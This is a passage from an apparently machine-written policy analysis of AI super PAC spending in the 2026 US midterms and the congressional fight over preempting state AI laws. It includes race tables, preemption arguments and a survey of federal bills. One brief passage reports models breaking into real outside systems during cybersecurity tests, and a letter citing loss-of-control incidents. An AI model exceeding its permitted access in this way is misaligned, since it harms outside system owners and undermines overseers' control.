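AI election spending largely stopped after the primaries. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network still held $34 million.

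Sledge and the campaign finance and industry observers he interviewed attribute this to the networks noticing how unpopular AI had become. Public anger over data centers and jobs had grown during the year, and a candidate in a close race might not want an AI group's help. Build American AI kept advertising, but in August it announced a campaign defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

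### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. About $170 million of the $250 million reported in many headlines was crypto money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million on the losing side of the first twelve competitive races called. More than $64 million of that was also crypto money, spent on the Ohio Senate race alone.

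The table covers seven close or closely watched races in which Leading the Future or Public First spent money. It uses figures from Sataua and White and leaves out the crypto money.

| Race | AI network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future, a pro-data center super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
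| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
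| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races in the table, and Public First's side won two of four. The South Carolina figure is uncertain because White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, but by either figure it was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race. A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

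Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reported. Its own Republicans had mostly lost too.

### How safe seats make a high win rate

Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which can make a network look far more successful than it is. The clearest numbers come from Fairshake, whose spokesman said that its side had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money had gone to losing candidates.

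A group with no influence could do nearly as well by backing the same 74 favorites and choosing by coin toss in the other 18 races. On average, it would win 83 of 92 races, or 90 percent. White found that AI super PACs, like the crypto ones, won every race that was safe for their candidates.

White also found that neither industry conceded in its public statements that the election had gone badly. Given Leading the Future's stated goal, money spent on safe seats is not wasted, because a member from a safe district has the same vote on preemption as one who barely won, and may remember who helped. The spending could therefore buy goodwill in Congress without changing any election result, and a win rate does not measure that goodwill.

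### The Democratic wave

Even the losses in competitive races are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Democrats won control of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

Predicting a Democratic win in every race, with no knowledge of AI spending, would have been right in six of the seven races in the table. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts's main opponent was an independent. According to Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, the wave was also a bit more than four points larger than public information had suggested. Graham lost South Carolina by 4.4 points, so the unexpected part of the national swing could account for the loss on its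 own.

The money may still have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and its count shows what Democratic campaigns thought would work but doesn't measure the effect on votes.

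The ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of the public mood, since voters were deciding on the issue rather than on a party's candidate. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, but those measures were about construction projects, not preemption.

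## The case against preemption and the points in dispute

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general objected publicly, as did the House Freedom Caucus, the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm, dozens of Democrats in Congress and more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete. Some opponents of preemption reject any federal limit on state AI laws, while others would accept one in exchange for a strong federal law.

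### The opponents' case

Opponents' most direct argument was that people would lose protections they already had and get nothing in return. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that the moratorium would probably preempt more than 200 state laws. The 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium were defending such laws.

Some Republican opponents in Congress, such as Senator Josh Hawley, disliked giving large technology companies special treatment, while others wanted to protect state authority, according to the consultant to anti-moratorium groups who spoke to Obsolete. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida pointed to child safety rules for AI that he had signed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene refused to vote for "destroying federalism for 10 years" and threatened to oppose the whole budget bill, which had passed the House by one vote.

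The Senate's offer of broadband money did not remove the objection about state authority. Gabe Weil, a law professor, noted that in many states the governor alone could accept the money and so bind the state to the moratorium for years after leaving office.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, argued from experience that states act when Congress does not. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite industry warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He also accused companies of telling states to leave the matter to Congress while "making it impossible for Congress" to act.

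Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected more narrowly, to preemption without a federal replacement. In a 2025 New York Times op-ed, he sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote, it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". His objection is more credible because the moratorium would have freed his own company from state rules too. Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that would preempt some state laws.

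Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI takes a similar position in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calling "one-to-one preemption" a very reasonable compromise. Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier developers with strong federal rules on the same subjects. All other state AI laws would stay in force.

Many advocacy groups want a federal floor instead of preemption. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, co-founded Public First. Public Knowledge signed the letter but also backed a House bill that would preempt some state laws, according to Capitol Releases.

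### Whether state laws conflict or only differ

Supporters of the moratorium often described state AI laws as "conflicting". Obsolete asked them to name two laws that required a company to do mutually exclusive things. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute answered that state legislation contained 57 definitions of AI, but did not give an example of such a conflict when pressed. His institute does not disclose its donors, though he told Politico that they included "Silicon Valley and Austin types".

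The strongest apparent example of a conflict between state laws involves hiring. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to keep hiring data to prove that their software did not discriminate, while California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted. If a company that hires in both states gets a deletion request for a record that Colorado requires it to keep, it can keep the record and obey both laws, because California lets companies retain data that another legal obligation requires.

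A company would still need to work out which records the Colorado duty covered, because California's exception would not protect the rest. That is a burden, but a much smaller one than facing two duties it could not both meet. Colorado has since replaced its law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous, so the example may no longer apply.

The state laws that the industry most wanted to block are similar. Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical", though Illinois also requires independent audits. A developer could probably write one safety framework for all three states and adjust the details.

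Counts of bills and definitions do not measure compliance costs. Bullock writes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 through a bare-bones framework that covers its safety practices in general terms, which suggests that the minimum cost of obeying that law is low. But this does not show what a startup would spend to comply with state rules about hiring or consumer protection, the kind of burden that worried Perault at Andreessen Horowitz.

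A company could prove that the laws conflict by naming two duties it cannot obey at once. The cost claim could be tested only if developers published what they spent on complying with SB 53 and how much the New York and Illinois laws added. If those two laws added little, the patchwork would be cheap for frontier developers, though it might not be for smaller firms.

Such figures would not settle the whole argument. Obsolete points out that companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them. This makes differing laws manageable, but it also gives the strictest state the national influence that the industry objects to. Although the two sides largely agree about how companies behave, they disagree about who should have the power to decide.

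### State laws and competition with China

OpenAI was probably right that state laws bind American developers more than Chinese ones, but much the same would be true of a federal safety law. The argument is therefore more an objection to regulating American developers at all than to letting states do it. However, the federal government, unlike the states, controls foreign trade and could use that power against a foreign developer that ignored American rules.

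Opponents reply that China already regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does. In June 2025, for example, Chinese companies temporarily disabled image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams. Obsolete argues that such restrictions had not stopped Chinese developers from cutting the American lead from a reported several years to months.

The reply shows that strict rules and fast progress can coexist, but nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have moved faster without the rules. Losing one feature during exams is also a small burden compared with, for example, having to retrain a model.

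American state laws would affect the race only if they slowed developers down noticeably, and the laws on frontier models are not well suited to doing that. Publishing a framework, reporting an incident or hiring an auditor takes staff time, but none of these duties requires a developer to wait for a state's permission to release a model. The most dramatic interruption came from the federal government on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

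SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so OpenAI's claim is now easier to test. The best evidence for it would be a case in which an American developer delayed or withheld a model because of a state law while a Chinese competitor released a comparable one.

### Voluntary cooperation as an exchange for preemption

Officials can start the voluntary testing in OpenAI's 2025 proposal without waiting for Congress, and companies may speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. The September letter called recent voluntary commitments "a step forward", but added that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

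In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with the National Security Agency leading the tests of their cyberattack capabilities. The Fable 5 export controls followed less than two weeks later. Bullock describes a government apparently caught by surprise and relying on powers that Congress had not designed for AI. The voluntary program was too new for this to be a fair test of it, but officials who were alarmed about a model did turn to compulsory controls.

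The record on company disclosures is mixed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. Voluntary disclosure can therefore include information that reflects badly on a company. The September letter accused AI companies of not being "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". It listed no undisclosed cases, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company's list is complete.

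A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee useful information either, as xAI's thin framework shows. Bullock argues that California cannot realistically make xAI match its competitors, because SB 53 sets few requirements for a framework's contents. He would give a federal agency the power to set minimum standards.

By late 2026 the purely voluntary exchange had lost much of its support. OpenAI had offered audits and incident reports in its June blueprint, and the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Those audits could directly test the case for OpenAI's original exchange, which will look stronger if auditors find little that companies had not already disclosed.

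### The first bipartisan replacement

The last dispute is whether Congress would replace the state laws it removed. The preemption law that the White House requested in March 2026 would cap how strictly states could regulate AI, though the executive order that led to the request had called for some exemptions.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave a more detailed answer in June. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

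In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require them to report incidents and hire licensed auditors. It would authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had a $15 million budget, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

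Bullock criticizes the draft's preemption but makes a strong case for its federal rules. Under the Illinois law, a developer pays its own auditor, and the audit has to meet only "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors would therefore have a reason to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the license of an auditor that ignored them. He argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run such a system.

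Accounts differed on what would happen to the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them, while Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing the laws and preempting them. Many of the laws' duties would continue as federal duties, which state attorneys general could enforce but state legislatures could not make stricter.

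Trahan's office also said that states could keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. Bullock doubts that courts would uphold this distinction. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as "a command to slaughterhouses".

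A state law on children's chatbots could fail in the same way if it applies to companies that operate chatbots but they can comply only by having the underlying model retrained. A court could treat the law as a command to the developer and block it. Bullock thinks Idaho's chatbot law might be at risk for this reason, and that Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material almost certainly would be. He is more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable.

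Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. Carson said that the draft turned the state floor into a "federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that she also faced opposition from Massachusetts progressives. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed as a test that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock judged that the draft failed a similar test, calling its safety framework the best yet proposed but the bill as a whole net-negative.

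### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the proposed preemption considerably in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. It would preserve state laws that protect minors or regulate the use of AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing duties.

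This was close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had wanted. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", as quoted by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

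Anthropic's own draft bill became public in October. It would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company called these "sensible policies".

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. The thresholds alone cannot explain the difference, because the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

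On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would leave room for state laws while requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, imposing civil penalties, and giving the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would let Utah set its own safeguards.

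Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious frontier AI bills, including the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. His bill would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

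The timing suggests the midterms had an effect, since both House plans appeared about two weeks after the Democrats' victory. But the summer's security incidents had already strengthened the case for regulation.

| Proposal | Effect on stricter state rules for frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Ceiling | A request to Congress |
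| Great American AI Act, June | Ceiling for three years, covering AI development in general | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier safety provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House, then revised |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Ceiling, with some state laws preempted | Anthropic has promised changes |
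| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Floor | Summary published, with full text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Floor | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Floor | Proposed in the Senate |

### Prospects after the midterms

Any bill Congress does not pass by early January will expire with the current session, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

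A new ceiling would need Democratic leaders' cooperation, and many in their party opposed preemption even when it came with federal rules. The House Democrats' AI commission had said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A floor has better prospects in Congress but would probably need some Republican votes in the Senate. It would also need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws.

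Wiener's privacy example suggests that Congress could easily pass nothing. Opponents of the moratorium would see much less harm in that than they would have in 2025, because the state laws would remain in force. The country would still lack the federal auditing system that Bullock considers beyond the capacity of the states.
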